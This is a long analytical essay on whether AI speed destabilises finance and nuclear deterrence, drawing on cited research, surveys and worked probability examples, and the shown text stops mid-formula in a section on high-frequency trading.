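| All | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose a system has a strength of 0.25 and investors can estimate it almost exactly. If all of them are people, they stay and each gains 6. If half of them are AI, the strength is below the new threshold of 0.3, so everybody runs. The AI investors and half of the people get out with 0, and the other half of the people lose 4 each.

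Each AI investor is safe if it runs, because it is sure to get out and avoids losing 4. But the AI investors would also have done better if everyone had stayed, since each would have gained 6. None of them can bring that about alone, because an investor who stays while the others run loses 4.

Danielsson and Uthemann describe a race in which the first to sell gets a good price and the last may go bankrupt, but their formula doesn't model that race. Everyone chooses once, and an AI investor that runs receives 0 however early it moves. Speed matters in the formula only because it makes AI investors certain to get out. In effect, people's failed attempts to withdraw keep the system stable, and AI investors remove that protection. If people could also always get out, the threshold would be 0.4 whatever AI's share.

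The result also assumes that people's chance of success, p, stays the same as AI investors arrive. If the AI investors took all the buyers and p fell to 0, a market that was half AI would have a threshold of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the same as with people alone. The numbers are illustrative, and Danielsson and Uthemann don't estimate from market data how often people or AI systems succeed in withdrawing.

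Better information, by contrast, leaves the basic threshold in their model at c/b, but investors make fewer needless withdrawals from a sound system and run more completely from a weak one. Investors who rely heavily on the same data may also run together simply because each expects the others to run. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises faster and more severe.

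### Fast decisions and slow weapons

One objection to the military argument is that decisions may become faster while weapons don't. A ballistic missile that takes 30 minutes to cross an ocean takes just as long when a computer orders the launch. If the government under attack needs five minutes to launch its own missiles, it must decide by minute 25, however fast its software is. If the software identifies the attack sooner, the government has more time to check the warning. It has a reason to launch earlier only if it would lose more weapons or lives by waiting.

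This objection is strong for nuclear missiles as long as neither side can destroy the other's forces without warning, but it is weaker where an attack takes effect almost as soon as someone orders it. Cyber operations, lasers and drones already within range of their targets have little or no travel time, so the speed of decisions can determine how fast the fighting moves.

People who worry about flash wars reply that a fast conflict can start a slower one. Suppose two states' cyber programs attack each other automatically, and one program spreads into computers that the rival state uses to command its nuclear forces. As its systems fail, that state may think its rival is preparing a nuclear strike and sharply raise its estimate of p, even though the missiles are no faster than before. Altmann and Sauer see a similar danger in swarms that could attack the antennas and sensors of nuclear forces.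 Even if a swarm's owner doubted that such an attack would succeed, the possibility would make its rival more nervous.

For this to end in nuclear war, leaders would still have to misread the damage and then act on their mistake before someone corrected it. The slow stage gives people a chance to stop what the fast stage began, and history gives some reason to think they would. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, although accidents have often raised tensions between states. When they discuss whether crises escalate by mistake, they cite an article by the political scientist Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen".

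In those crises, however, people had time to think. Altmann and Sauer point out that Cold War officers could check a warning because missiles took at least 10 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. That record is reassuring about nuclear missiles, which still take as long to arrive, but it is little guide to weapons that must respond to each other in a fraction of a second.

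## The view that interpretation, not action, is the bottleneck

Cold War officers who received a missile warning spent the minutes before possible impact working out whether it was real. Some researchers think this kind of interpretation determines how quickly most crises unfold. Machines have made detection and action faster, but people still need about as long as before to judge what an event means. A first mover with better machines therefore acts sooner but is not much surer that it should act.

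This view conflicts with current American policy. In *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, published by the Lowy Institute, Ved Shinde quotes Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, telling an audience in Texas that the winning method was to "accelerate like hell".

### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what kind of aircraft produced a radar echo. Judgement means deciding what matters and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Their example in The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* is a weather forecast. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but a person must decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

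In the strike-or-wait game, prediction supplies p and judgement supplies the costs F, S and M, so two governments with the same estimate of p may still have reason to act differently.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier, because someone has to decide what to do about each prediction. A staff that receives 20 possible targets an hour can spend three minutes on each. If software finds 200 an hour, the staff must either let a queue build up or spend 18 seconds on each.

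A commander can avoid the queue by making the judgement beforehand and writing it into rules. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this works only for some tasks:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well: supply, administration | Machines make dangerous errors: targeting mistakes |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines do best together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

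Nuclear warning belongs on the right-hand side because there are no data from a real case. No state has ever fired nuclear-armed missiles at another.

In their scheme, machines do some of the interpreting. They put prediction under "orient" in Boyd's loop, and Georgia Tech's summary of their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), describes prediction as the interpretation of data. Software can quickly identify a moving dot as a warship, but it takes longer to work out why the ship is there and to decide how sure one must be before acting.

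An article published by CSIS, an American think tank, expects the boundary between machine prediction and human judgement to blur. A program that ranks a commander's options has already given some weight to each outcome, and a commander in a hurry may accept those weights along with the ranking.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make wars longer and less decisive, which is nearly the opposite of a flash war. They expect staffs to have more to coordinate, and enemies to try to confuse the people whose judgement guides the machines. Their evidence comes mainly from business and from earlier waves of military automation. They also point to the first months of the war in Ukraine, when AI mostly helped the defenders hold out. Raska, writing later about the same war, describes Ukrainian forces striking before the Russians can respond. The two accounts are compatible, because faster strikes don't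 necessarily end a war sooner.

### Warnings that arrive before understanding

In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan inaugurated a new president, China held military exercises around the island. Taiwan reported the ships and aircraft, but their presence didn't reveal whether Beijing was sending a political message, trying to coerce Taiwan or preparing to attack. Dennis Phua uses the case in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) to describe a gap between warning and understanding, and he thinks AI may widen it.

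Software can flag an unusual movement within seconds, but leaders still have to compare explanations, consult allies and consider how their response will look. Phua observes that leaders often need less confidence to respond than to reach a conclusion, because a small precaution seems safer than doing nothing. So they respond before reaching a conclusion, and the response changes the situation they are trying to understand. Extra surveillance flights, for example, may look to the other side like preparation for an attack. If the other side then raises its readiness, leaders have to interpret a second event that they caused.

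Phua proposes four questions for leaders to ask before they act on a warning from an AI system:

- Can others see the response?
- Can leaders reverse it if later information changes the assessment?
- Does it create commitments that are difficult to undo?
- Does it narrow their options before they are confident about what the event means?

Here is how four possible responses might compare:

| Response | Visible? | Reversible? | Creates commitments? | Narrows options? |
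|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask more analysts to study the warning | No | Yes | No | No |
| Recall crews to their bases | Perhaps | Yes | No | Slightly |
| Send warships towards the area | Yes | Yes, but the rival may already have reacted | Some | Somewhat |
| Publicly promise to defend an ally | Yes | Only at a cost to credibility | Yes | Yes |

The questions don't show how to weigh one answer against another. For example, a response that nobody can see is unlikely to provoke a rival but also can't deter one. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes the greater danger and that faster warning can strengthen deterrence. He also says that the exercises around Taiwan were not an AI crisis, so they illustrate his concern but don't test it.

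### Success with an outdated picture

A fast decision cycle can also run for a long time on an interpretation that is no longer correct. In Small Wars Journal's *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026), the psychologist Brandt Smith imagines a military unit whose AI-assisted targeting works well at first. Its analysts become confident and ask fewer questions. When the enemy changes its habits and results get worse, the analysts adjust thresholds and collect more data, but they don't ask whether the pattern they track still means what it did.

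Smith says AI speeds up observing, deciding and acting while orientation lags behind. Goldfarb and Lindsay say AI speeds up orientation and leaves people with harder decisions. They disagree largely about labels, because in both accounts software quickly applies an existing picture of the world, and people are slow to notice that the picture no longer fits.

Suppose half of the unit's strikes hit the wrong target once the enemy has changed its habits, and the staff reviews its assumptions once a week. Before the review, up to 35 strikes go wrong at 10 strikes a day, and up to 350 at 100 a day. But the faster unit also gets evidence of the change sooner, since about 50 of its strikes have failed by the end of the first day. The higher speed leads to more damage only if nobody checks the results or if people explain the failures away, as Smith fears they learn to do after a run of success.

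Smith proposes questioning a method while it is still working. Staff would write down their current interpretation and at least one competing one, then define what would show each to be wrong. He supports the argument with an invented case and a simple simulation that he calls illustrative, so he offers a plausible mechanism but no estimate of how often it occurs.

Careful interpretation has its own risk. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* that a situation keeps changing while a staff studies it. Officers who act on a single snapshot may respond to conditions that no longer exist, but if they take longer, they may miss the moment when action would have worked.

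### Why a faster alarm is not a better one

Suppose a warning centre divides time into short windows, and one window in 10,000 contains a real attack. That is far more attacks than any country faces, but it keeps the numbers manageable. The centre's sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet windows. A million windows then look like this:

| | Number of windows | Alarms |
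|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 99 |
| No attack | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms are real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

Many people expect a much higher figure because they consider the sensor's accuracy but forget how rare attacks are. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives a similar example from the search for extraterrestrial life. If ten radio signals in a million are artificial and a detector classifies 99.9% of signals correctly, only about 1% of the signals it flags as artificial really are.

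If the sensor reported after one second instead of one minute, the numbers in the formula would not change, so an alarm would still be correct 9% of the time. But if operators used the extra speed to check 60 times as often, with the same error rate per check, they would get 60 times as many false alarms for the same number of attacks, and fewer than 0.2% of alarms would be real.

A second sensor of equal quality helps far more, provided its errors are independent of the first's. If the centre requires both sensors to raise an alarm, it detects about 98 of the 100 attacks instead of 99, and it gets a false alarm in only one quiet window in a million. When both raise an alarm, it is real about 99% of the time.

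A government with a strike threshold of one third waits after the first alarm, when p is 0.09, and strikes after the second, when p is 0.99. Waiting ten minutes for the second sensor can therefore change the decision, but getting the first alarm sooner can't.

The initial estimate of 1 in 10,000 matters as much as the quality of the sensor. If a crisis has already raised the chance of an attack in a given window to 1 in 100, a single alarm is correct about 91% of the time. Radar cannot supply the initial estimate, so two governments with identical radars can draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm if they started with different views of their rival's intentions.

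*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to warn leaders now or wait. The analyst updates the probabilities after each signal and projects how the crisis could develop. She then compares the consequences of a false alert with those of a warning that comes too late for the planned response. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. Faster receivers wouldn't have helped, because the fleet wasn't sending radio signals. However, Blum and Paté-Cornell knew that the attack had happened, which makes it easier to see what the silence meant.

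### How long detection takes

Signs of an attack often build up over many readings. Quickest detection, a branch of statistics, studies how soon someone can notice a change while keeping false alarms rare. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the field to factory quality control, where the statistician Page proposed a running score in the 1950s. Each reading raises the score if it is more typical of a fault than of normal operation, and lowers it if it is less typical. The score can't fall below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a set level.

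Let D be the information in a reading, meaning the average amount by which a reading raises the score once the change has happened. Let γ be the average number of readings between false alarms that the operator will accept. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, state the classic result, which Lorden proved for large values of γ:

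mean delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in AI-generated text, gives the reason. Limiting false alarms to an average of one every γ readings requires ln(γ) units of evidence, and each reading supplies D units on average, so detection takes about ln(γ)/D readings. No method with the same false-alarm limit can manage with many fewer, however fast the computer.

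Suppose a warning centre takes one reading a minute, each with 0.5 units of information, and accepts one false alarm in ten years. An average reading during an attack then multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1.6. Ten years contain about 5.26 million minutes, the natural logarithm of that number is 15.5, and 15.5 / 0.5 gives a delay of 31 minutes. If the response takes another five minutes, the possible improvements compare as follows:

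| Change | Detection | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 minutes | 5 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Action takes 5 seconds | 31 minutes | 5 seconds | 31 minutes |
| Each reading carries twice the information | 15.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 20.5 minutes |
| One false alarm every 38 hours | 15.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 20.5 minutes |

Doubling the information saves about 15 minutes, three times as much as nearly eliminating the acting delay. The centre could save the same 15 minutes by lowering the alarm threshold, but it would then have a false alarm about every day and a half. Because of the logarithm, reducing false alarms from one a decade to one a century adds less than five minutes.

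These figures favour the view that interpretation is the bottleneck partly because of how the example is set up. A sensor that took a reading every second, each with the same 0.5 units, would detect the attack in about 39 seconds. Faster sensing shortens interpretation when each reading adds new information, but often it doesn't. The basic theory assumes that errors in successive readings are independent, yet 60 readings of the same sunlit cloud within a minute may all contain the same error.

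The theory also assumes that the operator knows what readings look like before and after the change. That is realistic for a machine that has broken down many times, but much less so for a surprise attack by an enemy who has never attacked before. But a missile launch produces so much heat that a single reading may carry far more than 0.5 units. The slow part of the decision may then be working out who launched the missile and why.

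### When AI can speed up interpretation

People more optimistic about AI reply that it can also speed up interpretation by combining many sources. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that several Chinese analysts expect AI to improve the data from nuclear warning sensors, help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide. Combining sensors can also reduce the effect of noise in any one of them and keep the system working if one fails. The arithmetic supports this reply. If software can compare two independent sensors in seconds, a government gets a fast answer that is correct about 99% of the time.

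Confirming a warning with a second source works when the sources fail for different reasons. The US military follows a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two different kinds of source must confirm a missile attack before it retaliates. The main sources are heat-detecting satellites and ground-based radars. Sunlight that causes a false reading in a heat sensor has no effect on a radar. The Nautilus Institute says US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, uses the same rule to rate the threat from a possible launch.

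Combining data from separate sensors can weaken the check each provides on the other. An operator who sees only a combined verdict, such as a 97% chance of attack, may be unable to tell whether both sensors support it or one faulty sensor has dominated the result. Richter and Tom think China's military is drawn to combined verdicts because it values a fast response. They rely on published Chinese writings and say they can't determine with high confidence whether China also requires separate confirmation. A system could show each sensor's assessment beside the combined verdict.

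Shared errors reduce the value of a second source quickly. With the same two sensors as before, everything depends on how often the second gives a false alarm when the first has done so:

| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm | Share of joint alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | about 50% |
| 100% | 9% |

A government that believes its sensors are independent will read every joint alarm as 99% certain, even if the true figure is 50%. It can make the same mistake by treating a rival's reaction to its own precautions as independent confirmation of an attack.

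AI models from different companies are a weak substitute for different kinds of sensor. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of hundreds of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

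Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions about real events. At that level, averaging the three forecasts is worth about 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2, averaging three of their forecasts is worth about 2.1 independent ones. The figure for the models probably overstates how alike they are, because all three are scored against the same yes-or-no outcomes, so an event that nobody could have foreseen produces errors in all three. Newer models have also since replaced the ones Spiro used.

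A vote among models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in rough numerical estimates. Pooling 15 models did not reduce their shared bias, whereas independent errors would have shrunk almost fourfold. None of these tests involved military warning, where a radar and a heat sensor may remain independent whatever software reads them. The results matter most for a centre that gives the same intelligence reports to several models and treats their agreement as confirmation.

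An enemy can also try to defeat the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to feed the systems false data or adopt tactics that the systems have never seen. Ramtin and colleagues show that a patient enemy who knows how many false alarms the defender will accept can keep his activity so close to normal that the detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm. For a centre that accepts one false alarm in ten years, this could turn a delay of minutes into one of years.

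In the model, such an enemy does less harm per reading in exchange for looking almost normal. The method suits a hacker who slowly copies files better than a state that launches a hundred missiles. It also means a defender can't treat a long quiet period as evidence of peace.

Faster action can still improve interpretation if people spend the saved time interpreting. In the warning-centre example, cutting the acting delay to five seconds frees almost five minutes. If commanders use that time to act sooner, the risk of a false alarm stays at one in ten years. If they wait for five more readings instead, the total time is still about 36 minutes, but the risk falls to about one in 120 years.

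## The view that speed can buy time and that secure retaliation matters more

Some researchers think that leaders would use the time fast machines save for checking, at least if they don't expect to lose their weapons while they wait. The machines would then let people act later. They also think that either side's speed matters less than secure retaliation, the ability to hit back after absorbing a first strike.

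### Dividing the warning time

A government that sees missiles coming has to detect the attack, decide what to do and carry out the decision before they land. The time left for deciding is

flight time − detection time − execution time

In the table below, execution always takes five minutes, and better software cuts detection from ten minutes to two. Each minute of deliberation has a 10% chance of exposing a false alarm.

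| Flight time | Detection | Left for deliberation | Chance that nobody exposes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 21% |
| 30 minutes | 2 minutes | 23 minutes | 9% |
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | None | 100% |
| 15 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 43% |

The software helps with either missile. But if missiles become faster while detection improves, leaders' time to decide still falls from 15 minutes to 8.

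Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that faster recognition of a launch could restore some of the time lost to faster missiles. Leaders could then rely less on quick, intuitive judgements made under pressure and more on slow, deliberate thinking.

Leaders do not have to use the time this way. A government with eight extra minutes might launch eight minutes earlier if it feared that a closer missile would kill its leaders or cut their communications first.

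A government that can retaliate after missiles land does not have to decide before they arrive. It can find out whether the alarm was false by waiting to see whether anything explodes. This gives leaders more time than any improvement in detection does.

### What secure retaliation does to the strike threshold

In the strike-or-wait game, a side has reason to strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above F / (F + S − M), where F is its loss from striking a peaceful rival, S is its loss if it waits and the rival strikes, and M is its loss if both strike. If its weapons can survive a first strike, it loses less by waiting, so S falls towards M. The next table keeps M at 60 and shows what happens when a faster attack also cuts F from 20 to 10.

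| Loss from being struck first (S) | Threshold with the slower attack (F = 20) | Threshold with the faster attack (F = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 65 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Speed lowers the threshold in every row except the last, but a side with an S of 65 must still be two-thirds sure of an attack before it strikes. That is above the one-half that Chassang and Padro i Miquel require for peace between rivals who are unsure of each other's estimates. When S equals M, striking first saves nothing, so a side would have to be certain of an attack to justify it.

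If the rival's forces can also survive a first strike, an attacker must expect more retaliation, which raises F. With an F of 60 and an S of 65, the threshold is 0.92.

In a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz says that if a state's ability to retaliate is secure, "it doesn't matter how fast somebody is coming at you." He means that deterrence should hold, although a fast attack could still do enormous damage.

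Retaliation also requires somebody to order it. Submarines full of missiles are little use if an attack kills the leaders and destroys their communications, which strategists call decapitation. The Soviet Union tried to solve this problem during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe how it worked in *Delegating Destruction*. Once someone switched it on, it checked radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

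Such a system can buy time. Leaders who trust it to retaliate even if they die don't need to launch on a doubtful warning. But that means trusting the sensors, the communications check and the officer. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

### Trust in machines and confidence in retaliation

Horowitz's article gives reasons to expect AI to make nuclear war more likely, and reasons to doubt that it will. A warning algorithm has to learn from simulated attacks, so it may make mistakes in a real crisis, and a military that trusted it completely might remove the officers who could catch those mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a warning of American missiles as a malfunction, but a future officer in his position might believe the algorithm.

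Other dangers come from how states might deploy and control their weapons. Overconfident leaders might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines, with nobody aboard to notice that something was wrong. Faster conventional war could also increase the pressure to adopt launch on warning and to delegate launch authority.

Horowitz points out that militaries want their systems to work and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, so they have good reasons not to hand warning over to software they can't properly test. People make mistakes too, and he notes in the interview that human warning officers, like software, train on simulated attacks. Uncrewed aircraft that stay in the air for months might make retaliation more secure, since an enemy couldn't destroy them at their bases.

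Horowitz thinks both sets of arguments could be right at different times, because trust in a new technology tends to pass through three stages.

In the first stage, people trust the technology too much. Horowitz cites experiments in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid hadn't flagged, and they followed its bad advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. He considers this stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability.

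Disappointment and accidents then lead people to trust the technology too little, even as it improves. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. In a warning centre, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm, wasting the time it had saved. Horowitz adds that a little excess distrust could help protect against overconfidence.

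In the last stage, calibration, experience brings people's trust into line with what the technology can do. This stage may be hard to reach in nuclear warning. Officers can learn how often a system raises false alarms, but without real attacks they can't learn how often it would miss one. Replacing the software often could also make some of their experience out of date.

Horowitz's main claim is that states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are in their ability to retaliate. The strike threshold shows one reason why. If an alarm is right 25% of the time but overconfident officers believe it is right 50% of the time, a state with a threshold of one third would strike because of their mistake. A state with a threshold of 0.8 would wait whichever figure it believed.

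He therefore worries more about North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, than about the United States. Public commitments only partly support this view. The United States, Britain, France and China have all made some commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Russia hasn't, despite its large arsenal, and it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, an underwater drone that could in theory wait for years off an enemy's coast.

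Horowitz expects states to avoid such weapons, but he calls Russia a large caveat. He suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. He also expects autocratic leaders to find automation attractive because they distrust their own soldiers. Confidence in retaliation is therefore one of several influences on whether states adopt these weapons.

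Militaries have only begun to use modern AI, and he says it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about its effect on nuclear stability. He favours an agreement that a person must always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but he recognises that states with insecure forces, whose signatures would matter most, may refuse to sign it.

### Whether AI could expose hidden weapons

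Retaliation is secure mainly because some weapons are hard to find. States hide missiles in submarines or move them on trucks, and AI might make both easier to track. Horowitz describes drones that follow mobile launchers, and sensors on the seabed in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. If this worked, faster machines would undermine the secure retaliation that is supposed to make speed unimportant.

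He doubts it will be easy. A launcher that drives at 60 km/h can be 20 km away by the time a missile with a 20-minute flight arrives, and faster software doesn't shorten the flight. Small underwater drones have limited power and struggle to communicate, so they can't easily follow a submarine and report where it is. Covering the necessary waters would also take a great many sensors.

An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its opponent's launchers. If it had a 90% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 0.5% chance of destroying them all, and on average five would survive. For an even chance, it would need a 98.6% success rate against each launcher. A state with only four launchers is much worse off, since the same 90% success rate would give the attacker a 66% chance of destroying them all.

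These figures are less comforting if one discovery, such as a pattern in how all the launchers move, reveals many of them at once. Leaders may also lose confidence in their protection before it actually weakens. If reports of better tracking raise a state's own estimate of S from 65 to 80, its threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5 even if the reports are wrong.

Attacking command systems might be easier than finding every launcher. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite a series of war games whose players included military officers and government officials. Some groups received a cyber tool that could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system, and many of them used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such a tool launched a nuclear attack. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have done so without it.

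### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state may also automate its weapons to frighten others into giving way. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that a nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer would launch regardless, unless somebody had programmed it to consider the consequences. A government could therefore make its threat more believable by giving up the power to change its mind.

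Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, and had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, humans would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

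| Participants | Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
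| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

The first group read that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the other two groups because a real system might let a person override the computer. Members of Parliament read both versions in random order, while each member of the public read only one.

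Oddly, the politicians became more willing to back down even though they didn't think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or that backing down may have been easier to justify to voters. In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest.

Threats can also work for reasons other than automation. Schwartz and Horowitz report that 35% of the first group thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after a vague warning that didn't mention one. After an explicit nuclear threat, with or without automation, the figure was 56%.

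Survey participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether Russia was bluffing. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what politicians would do in a crisis.

An automated threat is dangerous even if nobody defies it. In the scenario used in the survey of politicians, a sensor that mistook a flock of birds for NATO aircraft could start a nuclear war. If the system had a 0.1% chance of such an error each day, the risk over a 30-day crisis would be about 3%. Suppose automation raised the chance of NATO giving way by 9 percentage points, as a generous reading of the survey might suggest. Russia would then benefit on balance only if the harm it suffered from a mistaken launch were less than three times the benefit it expected from NATO giving way.

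In the first survey, automation raised participants' estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch by more than 13 points. The politicians' estimate did not rise significantly. Fear of an accident might deter a government from automating its weapons, but it might also make the threat more effective, because the other side would want to end the crisis quickly.

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger retaliatory forces partly because states that feel secure have less reason to automate for defence. Stronger forces wouldn't remove the temptation to automate for coercion. Having nuclear weapons also doesn't necessarily protect a country from such threats, since British politicians became more willing to back down even though Britain has them.

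### How often fear of attack has started a war

In his 1995 article on preemptive wars, Reiter counted only three cases among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) estimated that 29% of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997 were preemptive or preventive, within a range of 19% to 33%. A preventive war is an attack on a rival that seems likely to become dangerous later, not one that seems about to strike. Lindley couldn't separate the two types because his data don't show how soon the attackers expected to be attacked. His figure is much larger than Reiter's, which would be about 4% of the 79 wars, but the two are compatible because Lindley's also includes preventive wars.

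Lindley also found that the states that started these wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked. That fits Horowitz's worry about insecure states, although most of the wars had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

A bargaining example helps explain why preemption is rare. Two equally strong states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 20. If moving first brings no advantage, each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so both would accept any division that gives each at least 30. If the side that moves first wins 60% of the time, each expects 40 from striking first, and fewer divisions satisfy both. If it wins 75% of the time, each expects 55, and no division can satisfy both.

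Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a short online lesson, says that such large advantages are unusual, but that smaller ones still narrow the range of possible agreements and so can contribute to wars that nobody would call preemptive. Reiter's count would miss that effect. Secure retaliation widens the range by increasing each state's losses from war. If each state loses 60 by fighting instead of 20, even a 75% chance of winning is worth only 15 after subtracting those losses, and many divisions are better for both states than war.

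These counts come from wars whose leaders usually had hours or days to think. In the earlier example of strong mutual fear, a side with a 20% threshold attacked after four rounds. If each round takes a day, and each day brings a 50% chance that somebody clears up the misunderstanding, only about 6% of such scares last long enough to cause an attack. If each round takes ten seconds, nearly all do. Preemption could therefore become more common even if leaders were no more aggressive.

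Secure retaliation offers some protection even then. In that example the fear levels off at 50%, so a state with a threshold of 80% never attacks, whether the rounds take days or seconds. But this protection holds only if the weapons that must react quickly are also secure. Two states with drone swarms may still have reason to fire first with them, even if both have missiles safely hidden at sea.

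## Whose speed rises: evidence from financial markets

Crises between armed states are too rare to show what happens when only one side becomes faster, so financial markets are a much better place to look. In these markets, the first mover is the dealer who posts a price, and faster traders can exploit that price many times a day. Exchanges record the order of events to the millionth of a second, and losses are measured in money.

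Faster traders can harm a dealer by sniping, which means trading against her posted price after news has made it out of date and before she can cancel it. Suppose she offers to buy a share at £9.98 and sell it at £10.00, and news then raises its value to £10.10. A sniper who buys at £10.00 gains 10 pence, and the dealer loses 10 pence. She has to recover such losses from her other customers, so she widens the spread, the gap between her buying and selling prices. The spread is therefore a rough guide to how risky it is to post a price.

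### The race to cancel a price

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, modelled this contest. Their main example is a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades near New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. When the Chicago price jumps, dealers' prices in New York are out of date until the news arrives. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between the two cities, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting the trip to 8.5 milliseconds.

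In the model, N firms buy equally fast technology. One of them acts as the dealer, and the other N − 1 wait for her price to go out of date. When news breaks, all N firms see it at the same moment. The dealer sends a message to cancel her price, and each sniper sends an order to trade at it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and because these arrive together, it handles them in random order. The dealer escapes only if her message comes first, so she loses the race with probability

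(N − 1) / N

A dealer who is as fast as the snipers loses the race to the exchange half the time against one sniper, three quarters of the time against three and 90% of the time against nine. If all the firms halve their reaction times, their messages arrive sooner but still in random order, so her risk of losing stays the same. A dealer who is slower than the snipers loses every time.

The model also shows who pays for the race. Let h be half the spread, in pence, which the dealer earns whenever an ordinary investor trades with her. Suppose four investors trade each minute, and one piece of news each minute moves the share's value by 10 pence. An out-of-date price is then worth 10 − h to a sniper. Competition pushes h to the level at which investors' payments equal the value of the out-of-date prices:

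4 × h = 1 × (10 − h)

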